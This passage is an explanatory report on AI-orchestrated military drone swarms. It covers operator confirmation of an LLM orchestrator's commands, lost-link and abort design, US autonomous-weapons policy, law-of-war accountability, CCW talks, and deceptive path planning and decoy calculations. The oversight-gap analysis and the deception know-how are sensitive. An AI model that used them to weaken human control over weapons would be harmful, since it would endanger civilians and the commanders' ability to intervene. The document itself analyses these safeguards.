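Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so that the controller can catch mistakes. An orchestrator could do the same, but repeating the operator's words would only reveal words it misheard. For the operator to catch a misinterpretation, the orchestrator has to show the command it is about to send. For the move east, it would show a map with every affected boat, its route and its destination. For Line Bravo, it would have to show its definition of "threat" and the action that follows, and mark both as assumptions the operator had not stated.

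Ordinary software should generate the operator's display from the finished command. If the language model writes the read-back from the original order, the operator may approve a sentence that doesn't match what the vehicles receive. Ordinary software can also reject commands that send a vehicle outside the permitted area, require more fuel than it has or name a vehicle that doesn't exist. It can't detect a command that is valid but wrong, such as one that sends the wrong pod five kilometres east.

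Read-backs take time as well. If checking a map adds 5 seconds to a 10-second intervention, the fan-out in the earlier example drops from 13 to 9. Operators who confirm hundreds of harmless moves may also stop checking the map. It makes sense to let small, reversible movements go ahead at once and keep full confirmation for weapons, new areas and changes to a class of targets. Strachan similarly argues that people should state any delegation of authority clearly, limit it and be able to reverse it, and that the orchestrator should never infer it. In footage that NextGen Defense describes, Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator confirms an operator's orders before sending out ground vehicles and drones that find and attack a target.

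### What officials and OpenAI want to rule out

Several people told Manson that the idea of putting chatbots and voice commands into weapons has alarmed even some defence officials. They wanted generative AI to translate orders, not to control how drones behave. Some worried that it could turn speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

Two people told Manson that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions and have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. A company spokesperson described its involvement as cursory. OpenAI did not submit a bid, but two partners had included its open-source model in theirs, and the company would ensure that any use was consistent with its policies. By contrast, SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies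 join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

The limits are sensible, but they assume that translating an order can be clearly separated from deciding what to do, which is not true of the order about Line Bravo. A bid document that Manson saw placed OpenAI's software between the operator and the machine, in a section labelled "Orchestrator". In that position, a wrong translation can move real boats even if the model never steers one. The limits would also be hard to enforce, because a contractor can run and modify an open model on its own computers, leaving OpenAI few ways to find out whether somebody had used it for more than translation.

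### What the Pentagon had reported by November

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, who said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and cuts workload. The department plans to publish results after the challenge ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators had tested entries live and considered whether they reduced operator workload.

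The statement contained no measurements and came ten months after the start of a contest that was supposed to last six months. The phrase "at the center" could describe an operator who approves every strike or one who approves a single mission a day. The most useful results would be how many vehicles one person supervised, how many orders the software misread, and how many of those errors the operator caught before a vehicle moved.

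### When the link fails

All supervision depends on a link that jamming, buildings or distance can break. During OFFSET, vehicles regularly lost contact when they flew or drove between tall buildings. The guidance for the orchestrator challenge requires software to work with intermittent connections and show operators the true state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control", according to Breaking Defense. For example, if a boat travelling at 12 knots has been silent for ten minutes, the display should show a circle two nautical miles in radius around its last reported position instead of a single dot.

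A vehicle's lost-link behaviour determines what it does while it is out of contact with its operator. The operator keeps control if they can still change the outcome when it matters. Control is delegated in advance if the vehicle carries out a choice that a person made before the link failed, and lost if the vehicle does something important that nobody chose.

| Behaviour | What happens to control | Main risk |
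|---|---|---|
| Return | Delegated, and often regained on the way home | The mission ends, and the route may reveal the launch site |
| Hold | Kept, if the link comes back in time | The vehicle runs out of fuel, drifts or makes an easy target |
| Continue | Delegated, or lost if events have overtaken the order | An attack goes ahead that the operator would have stopped |
| Self-disable | Delegated, and then gone for good | A jammer or a fault can cost the owner the whole fleet |

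How much an operator delegates by telling a vehicle to "continue" after it loses contact depends on what the operator authorised. A boat that finishes mapping the seabed alone raises little concern. A drone that flies on to strike a fixed radar is carrying out a person's decision about a particular object, but if it loses contact at 10:00 and strikes at 10:40, nobody can intervene when a school bus arrives at 10:30. A drone with permission to attack any launcher for two hours will go on choosing targets that no person has seen.

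An enemy with a good jammer can choose when the operator loses contact with the drones. If the drones then return, hold or disable themselves, jamming protects the target. Armed forces therefore have a strong military reason to program drones to continue attacks without contact, even though mistakes matter most in attacks. A mixed design could partly resolve this conflict between military advantage and safety. For example, an armed drone could hold for two minutes, then disarm its warhead and fly home, while reconnaissance drones in the same group continue.

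In a swarm, a vehicle can lose contact with its operator while still in contact with its neighbours. If the only boat with a long-range radio sinks, the five remaining boats can still exchange messages, so a timer that starts when all messages stop would not start. Each boat should pass on the time of the latest message from a person. With the max-consensus method described earlier, the boats would soon agree on the most recent time and could switch to their lost-link behaviour once it was too old.

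### Recall and abort

A recall ends a mission and brings the vehicles back, while an abort cancels an attack that is under way. Both need a working link, enough time and a vehicle that can carry out the command. At 50 metres per second, a drone 1.5 kilometres from its target is 30 seconds from impact. An operator who spends those 30 seconds assessing another target will miss the chance to abort the attack.

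Calling off one bomber may not stop the attack on its target. When the operator tells a bomber to break off, its software drops the task. If the swarm assigns tasks by auction, the target is then open to bids again, and another bomber could take it and attack. An abort must therefore cancel the target for the whole group. If the group has split, the part that doesn't receive the cancellation will keep the target on its list.

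Permission that expires unless the operator renews it would deal with both lost messages and split groups. Borghoff and colleagues' design works partly this way, since each authorisation is a token with an expiry time. If permission to attack lasts 60 seconds, a drone that loses contact can start an attack for at most another minute. But a minute of jamming is then enough to stop every attack that has not begun. A commander might accept an hour-long permission to attack a radar on an empty hill, but even a minute may be too long if the radar is beside a town.

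## What law and policy require of human judgement

A US commander who lets armed drones act on their own must comply with the law of war and with Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version, from January 2023, doesn't ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each strike.

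### What the directive defines

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which attack unless a person stops them.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class of targets or a model of tank. A semi-autonomous weapon could therefore carry out an order to strike the launcher in a picture. An order to attack any tank in a valley before noon would need an autonomous weapon, even if the valley is small.

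In American terms, the drones in the Ukrainian trench attacks would be semi-autonomous if the operator marks a particular trench. They would be autonomous if the operator approves in advance an attack on whatever the reconnaissance drone finds in the zone.

Both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate", and the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 text without clarifying it.

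Other requirements make the phrase somewhat more specific. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon works against an adaptive enemy and completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. The display must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. But these rules allow a person to exercise judgement well before a strike and have no further part in it.

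Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often say the policy requires a human in the loop, though it doesn't. He had headed the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under the directive.

### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

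Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Another exemption, which matters more for swarms, lets supervised weapons select and engage "materiel targets" to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A group of drone boats could therefore shoot down attacking drones without senior review. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover firing on an approaching speedboat with a crew, since the boat is equipment but the people in it are not.

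A swarm that hunts launchers has no such exemption and needs both approvals, unless the deputy defense secretary waives them for urgent military need. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often officials have used the process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

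Companies can take part in the Swarm Forge trials without the directive's fielding approval, because tests and experiments don't count as fielding, but handing their swarms to units for operational use would count. The in-field learning that the organisers want is harder to accommodate, because an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The three senior officials can't review changes during a mission, so they would have to approve a range of changes beforehand, and evaluators would have to test that whole range.

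The testing rules address one problem with groups of drones by requiring "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which would include two drones striking the same target because a link failed during the auction that assigns targets.

### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, there appears to be no public text of the update and no public report that the Pentagon has issued one. An unpublished version may exist. Trump also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, so part of the new policy may stay secret even if the updated directive is published.

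The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) describes the update only in general terms. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly, a swarm that has lost contact with its operator would not be controllable. The new directive could settle whether a time limit set before launch is an adequate substitute.

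The memorandum also weakens a limit that had come from companies, by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can block the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The Pentagon had already decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That is a prediction, but if suppliers cannot set limits, more depends on the government's own rules. OpenAI's wish to confine its model to translating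 orders in the orchestrator contest would meet the same resistance if the Pentagon wanted to use the model for more than that.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth against a hurried revision in a letter sent a week after the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He argued that weaker testing could lead to strikes on American troops, allies or civilians. An enemy might even trick a hastily fielded weapon into such a strike, in the hope that the host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. There appears to be no public reply. Congress may also legislate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, drafts of the 2027 defence authorisation bill contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

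### What the targeting doctrine adds

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to attack, but it has not published the document. The only detailed public account is a June Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, by reporters who had seen the text.

According to the report, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' AI may require the armed forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

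A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine chapter is about the future, so the two don't contradict each other. But the directive wouldn't require the Pentagon to continue that practice. The statement also doesn't define "critical operational decisions". If sending the swarm is the only critical decision, a human could be in the loop without seeing any of the targets.

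### Which part is the weapon?

Suppose an unarmed scout drone films a launcher. An orchestrator recognises the launcher in the video and sends its coordinates to the nearest armed drone, which drops a guided bomb on it. No person has looked at the launcher. Taken one at a time, most of the parts seem to need no senior review:

| Object under review | How it looks under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
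| The bomb | A guided munition that flies to the coordinates it receives |
| The scout | Outside the directive, because it is unarmed |
| The armed drone | Semi-autonomous, if one assumes that a person chose the coordinates |
| The orchestrator | Arguably outside, because software alone is not a weapon system |
| The whole group | An autonomous weapon system |

The last row gives the most natural reading. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets selected by an operator, and the directive defines an operator as a person, so an orchestrator can't fill that role. The directive cites the Pentagon's military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined broadly as one or more weapons with the equipment, personnel and means of delivery they need. But nothing in the directive requires reviewers to assess the parts as one system. If the scout, the orchestrator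 and the armed drone come from separate programmes, each office could correctly report that its own product doesn't both select and engage targets.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose to close this gap in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The directive's definition is about a function, selecting and engaging targets without an operator, and doesn't depend on what the system is made of.
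2. In practice, people still apply it to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone.
3. Orchestration software can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike, and will soon do so without a person.
4. If the definition stops at the drone, the software that makes the decision escapes the rules on testing and accountability.
5. The definition should therefore cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

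The directive's wording supports the point about function. How officials apply the definition is harder to check, because the Pentagon doesn't disclose its reviews. The claim about orchestration software is partly a forecast. CSIS's main evidence is Delta, the Ukrainian system that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield and keeps drones out of each other's way. Delta shows how much a force can depend on such software, but in the typical strike the article describes, a commander still decides whether to attack.

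Bondar and Mande also cite the presidential memorandum, which they read as placing accountability at every level of command. The passage they rely on is about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, so it gives little support to a rule about targeting. The memorandum's requirement that AI systems be controllable is better evidence for their view.

The proposal's definition covers agents that can select and engage targets. It leaves out software that only ranks targets for an operator, even though the ranking may determine which targets the operator has time to examine. Elsewhere, the proposal would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that plans fuel deliveries, and three senior officials could not review everything of that kind.

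Bondar and Mande want a wider definition and faster adoption. They call for experiments with autonomy now and a single institution to run the effort. The new Autonomous Warfare Command could fill that role. It will have authorities like those of an armed service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the Pentagon should keep the directive's existing categories and only clarify the doubtful cases. It warns that confusion between terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" can mislead both the public and the forces using the weapons. The categories depend on who selects the target, which the article considers a workable test. But a weapon's technical ability doesn't settle its category, because armed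 forces often restrict what it may do. For example, Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to complete a mission with an operator supervising, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack.

One such case is a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may look for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The article also questions how narrow a "specific target group" has to be, but the glossary is clearer on this than the article suggests. It expressly excludes general classes, so an order to attack any armoured vehicle is too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The case of the scattered formation remains unresolved, because the operator did select those tanks but the drones may no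 longer be able to tell them from others.

The restrictions on Altius expose another weakness in the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous ones by what they are intended to do. A drone that could choose its own targets but has a setting that makes it wait for approval fits both definitions. The rules on senior review are based more on intention, since they exempt semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous operation. A change of settings could therefore turn an exempt weapon into one that needs review.

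The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Just Security also expects autonomy to move from single weapons to networks of connected platforms, and asks the Pentagon to say where those networks belong. The most useful change would be to require a review of the whole group of platforms as forces intend to use it, including any software that assigns targets. That would cover the scout, the orchestrator and the bomb without covering every program that supports an attack. But replacing one company's mission software with another's could then require a new review, which would take away much of the speed that buyers expect from common interfaces.

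### Thirty minutes over a road

American policy adds to the law of war, which applies to every armed force. Three rules of that law matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains the fullest version of these rules, but it accepts all three principles.

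Suppose a commander authorises a swarm to strike missile launchers in an area five kilometres square from 10:00 to 10:30. A road runs across the area, and nobody has seen traffic on it that morning. The swarm loses contact at 10:10 and continues, as it is programmed to do when the link is lost. At 10:18 eight civilian lorries enter the area at 30 kilometres per hour.

| Time | Event | What people had judged | What the software determined |
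|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The commander clears the attack | Launchers are lawful targets, the drones recognise them well enough, and few civilians are likely to be near | Nothing yet |
| 10:10 | The link fails | That the drones should continue, a choice made before launch | That contact was lost |
| 10:18 | The convoy enters | Nothing new | Whether each lorry is a launcher |
| 10:22 | A drone strikes a launcher beside the road as the lorries pass | Nothing new | Which object to hit, with which drone and when |

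"Launchers in this area" describes a class of targets, so the swarm counts as an autonomous weapon system under the directive from the start, and losing contact doesn't change that. If the commander had picked out three particular launchers at 10:00, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, but the convoy would be in the same danger.

The commander's judgement about distinction depended on the road being empty. Suppose the recogniser mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a launcher. That mistake can't happen when no lorries are in the area, but with eight, the chance of at least one is about 8 per cent, if the errors are independent. The recogniser is no worse than it was at 10:00, but the conditions under which the commander judged it good enough no longer hold.

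Proportionality is harder to leave to software. A drone might count the lorries and estimate how far fragments will fly, but it can't easily assess the military value of destroying the launcher. That value could be very high if the launcher is about to fire on a city and low if it has no missiles left. At 10:00 the commander weighed the value of the launchers against almost no expected harm, but nobody made the new comparison needed at 10:22.

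The law judges a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so it matters a good deal whether the traffic was foreseeable. The commander should have expected lorries if the road led to a market that opened at ten, but if the convoy was fleeing an unforeseen flood, the original assessment may have been reasonable even though civilians died.

Some precautions would have had little downside. The commander could have excluded the road from the area, or set the permission to end a few minutes after contact was lost. The drones could also have held fire while any unidentified vehicle was within 200 metres of the target. If the lorries drove 50 metres apart, the convoy was about 350 metres long and would have taken a minute and a half to clear that zone. A launcher might escape in that time, but a commander could weigh that risk beforehand. The rule would also have implemented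 the directive, which requires a drone that can't keep within the commander's limits to stop or ask for input, and with the link down it could only stop.

The duty to call off an attack raises the most difficult legal question. Staff at headquarters might see the convoy on a satellite image at 10:19 and have no way to alert the drones. Some lawyers treat the whole 30-minute operation as one attack, in which the commander must exercise judgement at the start and for as long as intervention is feasible. The strike at 10:22 could then be lawful if the commander planned carefully. Other lawyers treat each strike as a separate attack that needs its own assessment. On that view, the commander sent a weapon that would keep attacking after people could no longer assess each attack.

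"Meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners have used since about 2013, points towards the second view. It has no agreed legal definition either, but "control" suggests that a person can still affect what happens, whereas a person can exercise "judgment" beforehand and then lose contact. In this example, judgement took place at 10:00 and control ended at 10:10. The phrase doesn't specify how long a gap is acceptable for a commander, or how closely one person must watch each of thirty vehicles.

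### Who is responsible

An investigator would first question the commander who cleared the attack. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But responsibility for an attack doesn't make every civilian death a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. A commander who knew that the road was busy and still let the drones continue without contact could face a serious case. One with good reason to expect an empty road probably would not, although the state may still owe reparations if the strike broke the law.

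Command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders are liable for crimes they should have prevented or punished, is hard to apply to autonomous swarms. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software can't form criminal intent. Prosecutors would have to look at the commander's own decisions instead. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original targets would be responsible for unlawful strikes on the dispersed vehicles.

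Other people also made choices that led to the strike. An engineer wrote the rule to continue without contact, evaluators accepted the recogniser, and senior officials approved the weapon. If the evaluators knew that the recogniser confused lorries with launchers and didn't tell the commander, they should bear much of the blame. The law of war crimes was written mainly with soldiers and leaders in mind, so they may be more likely to face an inquiry or a civil claim than a prosecution.

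Investigators would need to know which program selected the target. The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technologies and data sources, but a one-way drone destroys its records when it explodes. In this example, the orchestrator's log would end at 10:10, so the other drones would have to store each target picture and message, and at least one would have to return. Without these records, the makers of the recogniser, the orchestrator and the drone could each blame another's product.

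Allied forces share these legal duties but word their policies differently. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, counts three formulations among Australia's coalition partners. In a combined swarm, one country's officer might approve strikes in an area and another country's drones might carry them out. Officers from both countries would need to agree before launch on who may change or withdraw that approval.

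### What the Geneva conference agreed

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts until 2028 to develop an instrument on these weapons. The conference left its legal status undecided, and the experts are also to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker, according to Anews.

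Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. It fell short of the binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

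In 2021, the ICRC proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons that don't directly target people. These would limit how long and over how wide an area the weapons operate, allow their use only where no civilians are present, and require human supervision that allows timely intervention. A swarm that attacks launchers would probably fall under these restrictions, unless its behaviour was too unpredictable. The swarm over the road would have broken the supervision requirement at 10:10 and the restriction on civilians at 10:18.

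According to the ICRC, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument. At the conference, nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Since the convention's 128 members act by consensus, any one of them could block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled earlier in the week.

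The News International doesn't report the reasons the American and Russian delegates gave in November. In earlier rounds both governments argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. American delegates added that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and they preferred non-binding principles. Russian delegates saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Both governments are partly right about existing law, because all three rules apply to the swarm over the road. But those rules don't settle whether the strike at 10:22 needed its own human judgement, a question that a new instrument could answer.

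If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, the same governments can block it. Supporters could then negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

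## How swarms deceive an adversary

The law of war restricts what a swarm may attack, but it lets armed forces mislead each other in many ways. Deception means causing a false belief that changes what the enemy does. For example, a few boats deceive a harbour's defenders if they approach from the north and draw the patrol craft there before the main group comes in from the south. The trick achieves nothing if the defenders expect the attack in the north but have no craft to move.

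Concealment keeps the enemy from noticing something. Jamming drowns out radar or radio signals, and its victims usually know it is happening. Saturation sends more real threats than the defence can handle, and it works even on defenders who understand what they face. Armed forces often combine these methods with deception. Jamming one stretch of coast, for example, can lead defenders to expect a landing there.

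Swarms can deceive in four main ways. A vehicle's signature is what sensors pick up from it, such as its radar echo, heat, sound or radio signals.

| Type | What the enemy wrongly believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | A harmless object is a threat or a valuable target | A drone without a warhead flies among armed ones |
| Imitated signature | A vehicle is of a different kind | A small boat returns a radar echo like a frigate's |
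| Feint | A secondary attack is the main one | Two boats attack in the north while ten wait in the south |
| Misleading route | A vehicle is going somewhere else | A boat heads for one harbour and turns late towards another |

The types overlap, since a decoy usually needs an imitated signature. All of them are older than drones, and a salvo can use them too, but a swarm can also adjust the deception during the mission. If the two boats feigning an attack in the north sink, the software can send two more, because vehicles can bid for the feint as they would for any other task.

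### Guessing where a boat is going

Misleading routes have the best-developed theory. It starts from the defender's problem of working out a vehicle's destination from its movements, which computer scientists call goal recognition. In 2010 Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner published a method that assumes vehicles don't waste effort. For each possible destination, it compares the lowest-effort route that includes the observed movements with the lowest-effort route that avoids at least some of them. The less extra effort the observed movements require, the more likely that destination is.

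Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), used a simpler version that needs only the vehicle's start and its current position:

cost difference = cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The goal with the lowest figure is the most likely. In effect, it is the goal the vehicle has made the most progress towards.

Suppose a boat moves on a grid, one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Its real destination, East Harbour, is six squares north and four squares east of the start. West Harbour is six squares north and four squares west, so both are ten squares away. If the boat's first move is east, it has nine squares left to East Harbour and eleven to West Harbour. The differences are −1 and +1, so a single move gives away the destination. If it goes north first, the harbours stay equally likely for six squares:

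| Squares travelled | Left to East | Left to West | Difference, East | Difference, West | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | −3 | −3 | Neither |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | −6 | −6 | Neither |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | −7 | −5 | East |

Masters and Sardina call a position deceptive if some false goal looks at least as likely as the real one. The last deceptive point is the last such position on the route, which the boat reaches here after six squares. Over the remaining four squares, the real goal looks more likely than any false one. The route is still only ten squares long, so the deception adds no distance.

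If each square is a nautical mile and the boat travels at 12 knots, the defenders learn its destination 20 minutes before it arrives. If it had moved east first, they would have had 45 minutes. A patrol boat that needs half an hour to reach East Harbour will now be too late, but one that needs ten minutes will still be in time.

No route can keep the secret any closer to East Harbour. Masters and Sardina showed that every position within a certain distance r of the real goal gives it away:

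r = (c + a − b) / 2

Here a is the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the false one, and c the distance between the two goals. In the example, r = (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4. With several false goals, the limit is the smallest r among them. If a false goal lies directly beyond the real one, r is zero and the boat can hide its destination until it stops. If the two goals lie in opposite directions from the start, r equals a, so the first move towards the real goal reveals it.

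Going straight north only keeps the observer undecided, which Masters and Sardina call "hiding the real". Strictly, this lies between concealment and deception, because the observer doesn't believe anything false. The alternative, "showing the false", is for the boat to sail to West Harbour and then east along the coast, which takes 18 squares instead of ten. The last deceptive point is still four squares short of East Harbour, but until the boat gets there, the defenders have a reason to send their forces west. A person would probably grow suspicious when the boat left West Harbour without stopping. A program that considers only the current position would keep favouring West Harbour until the boat was halfway between the two harbours.

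Masters and Sardina tested both approaches on 50 problems set on maps from computer games, with three false goals added to each. Routes that visited a false goal first were on average 74 per cent longer than the shortest route. Routes from a search that rejected every revealing position were only 15 per cent longer and stayed deceptive up to the limit. Even the shortest routes, planned without considering deception, were deceptive halfway to the limit in 40 per cent of cases.

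These results hold only if the observer doesn't expect to be deceived. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes one remedy, in which the observer rules out any goal if the vehicle strays too far from the best route to it. This could easily backfire here, because by the time the boat leaves West Harbour, it has strayed so far from the best route to East Harbour that the observer might rule out the real destination. Experience is a better remedy, since a trick that works once may not work in the same strait a week later. Researchers have begun to study observers who learn from repeated deception, for example in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026).

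Most of this work is also about a single vehicle. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) notes that earlier optimisation-based methods largely planned a single agent's route in a static environment. A group gives an observer more evidence, because each vehicle's course is a clue. If five boats go north and a sixth, low on fuel, takes a shortcut towards East Harbour, the sixth reveals where the whole group is going. Software that assigns tasks by fuel and distance will tend to make this mistake unless its designers also have it score plans for secrecy.

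But groups can also deceive an enemy in ways that one vehicle can't. Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment by Philip Root and colleagues, in which drones scouted the way for ground forces while an enemy watched. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so the enemy couldn't tell from watching them which road the ground forces would use. A swarm could divide the roads among its members as it would divide the sectors of a search.

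### Forty drones and twenty interceptors

Decoys draw interceptors away from armed drones. Suppose a raid consists of ten armed drones and 30 decoys, and the defenders have 20 interceptors, each of which stops one drone. If the defenders could recognise the armed drones, they would stop all ten and have ten interceptors left. If they can't, they can only choose 20 of the 40 drones at random. Each armed drone then has an even chance of getting through, so on average five do. The chance that the defenders stop all ten is about 1 in 4,600.

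Even if the defenders know that most of the drones are decoys, a crew can still be deceived into firing at a harmless drone because it looks like an armed one.

Decoys lose most of their value well before the defenders can recognise every one of them. Suppose a swarm has 10 armed drones and 30 decoys, the defenders have 20 interceptors, and a sensor labels 80 per cent of each type correctly. It will typically mark eight armed drones and six decoys as armed. The defenders can stop those 14 and use their last six interceptors on the remaining 26 drones, two of which are armed. On average, about 1.5 armed drones get through, compared with five if the defenders can't tell armed drones from decoys.

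Decoys are attractive mainly because they are cheap. According to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Russian Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, while open-source estimates for a Shahed-136 attack drone range from $50,000 to $70,000. At the midpoint of each range, the raid of ten Shaheds and 30 decoys would cost about $675,000. Without decoys, the attacker would need 25 Shaheds to get five past 20 interceptors, which would cost about $1.5 million.

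If the defenders in this calculation had 40 interceptors, no drone would get through, even if they could not recognise the decoys. Decoys work only while interceptors are scarce, so cheap interceptors may help a defender as much as better sensors would.

A salvo would do as well as a swarm until the interceptors have fired. After that, the five surviving armed drones in a salvo fly on to the targets their planners gave them, and the most important target may be left without a drone. A swarm could hold another auction and send the survivors to the five most valuable targets.

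### Decoys in the air war over Ukraine

Russia sends large numbers of Gerbera and Parodiya decoys alongside its Shaheds, the one-way attack drones it builds to an Iranian design. In March 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of the drones launched each day were Shahed-136s, but called the figure "extremely uncertain".

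Later counts of decoys are firmer. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest, 40 per cent, were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). For April 2026 the same institute counted 6,583 launches, including 4,335 strike drones, which leaves 34 per cent as decoys, according to ThreatCluster's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The open-source analyst Clément Molin put the share at 30 to 40 per cent in May, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026). The share could rise, since Frontliner reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during 2026.

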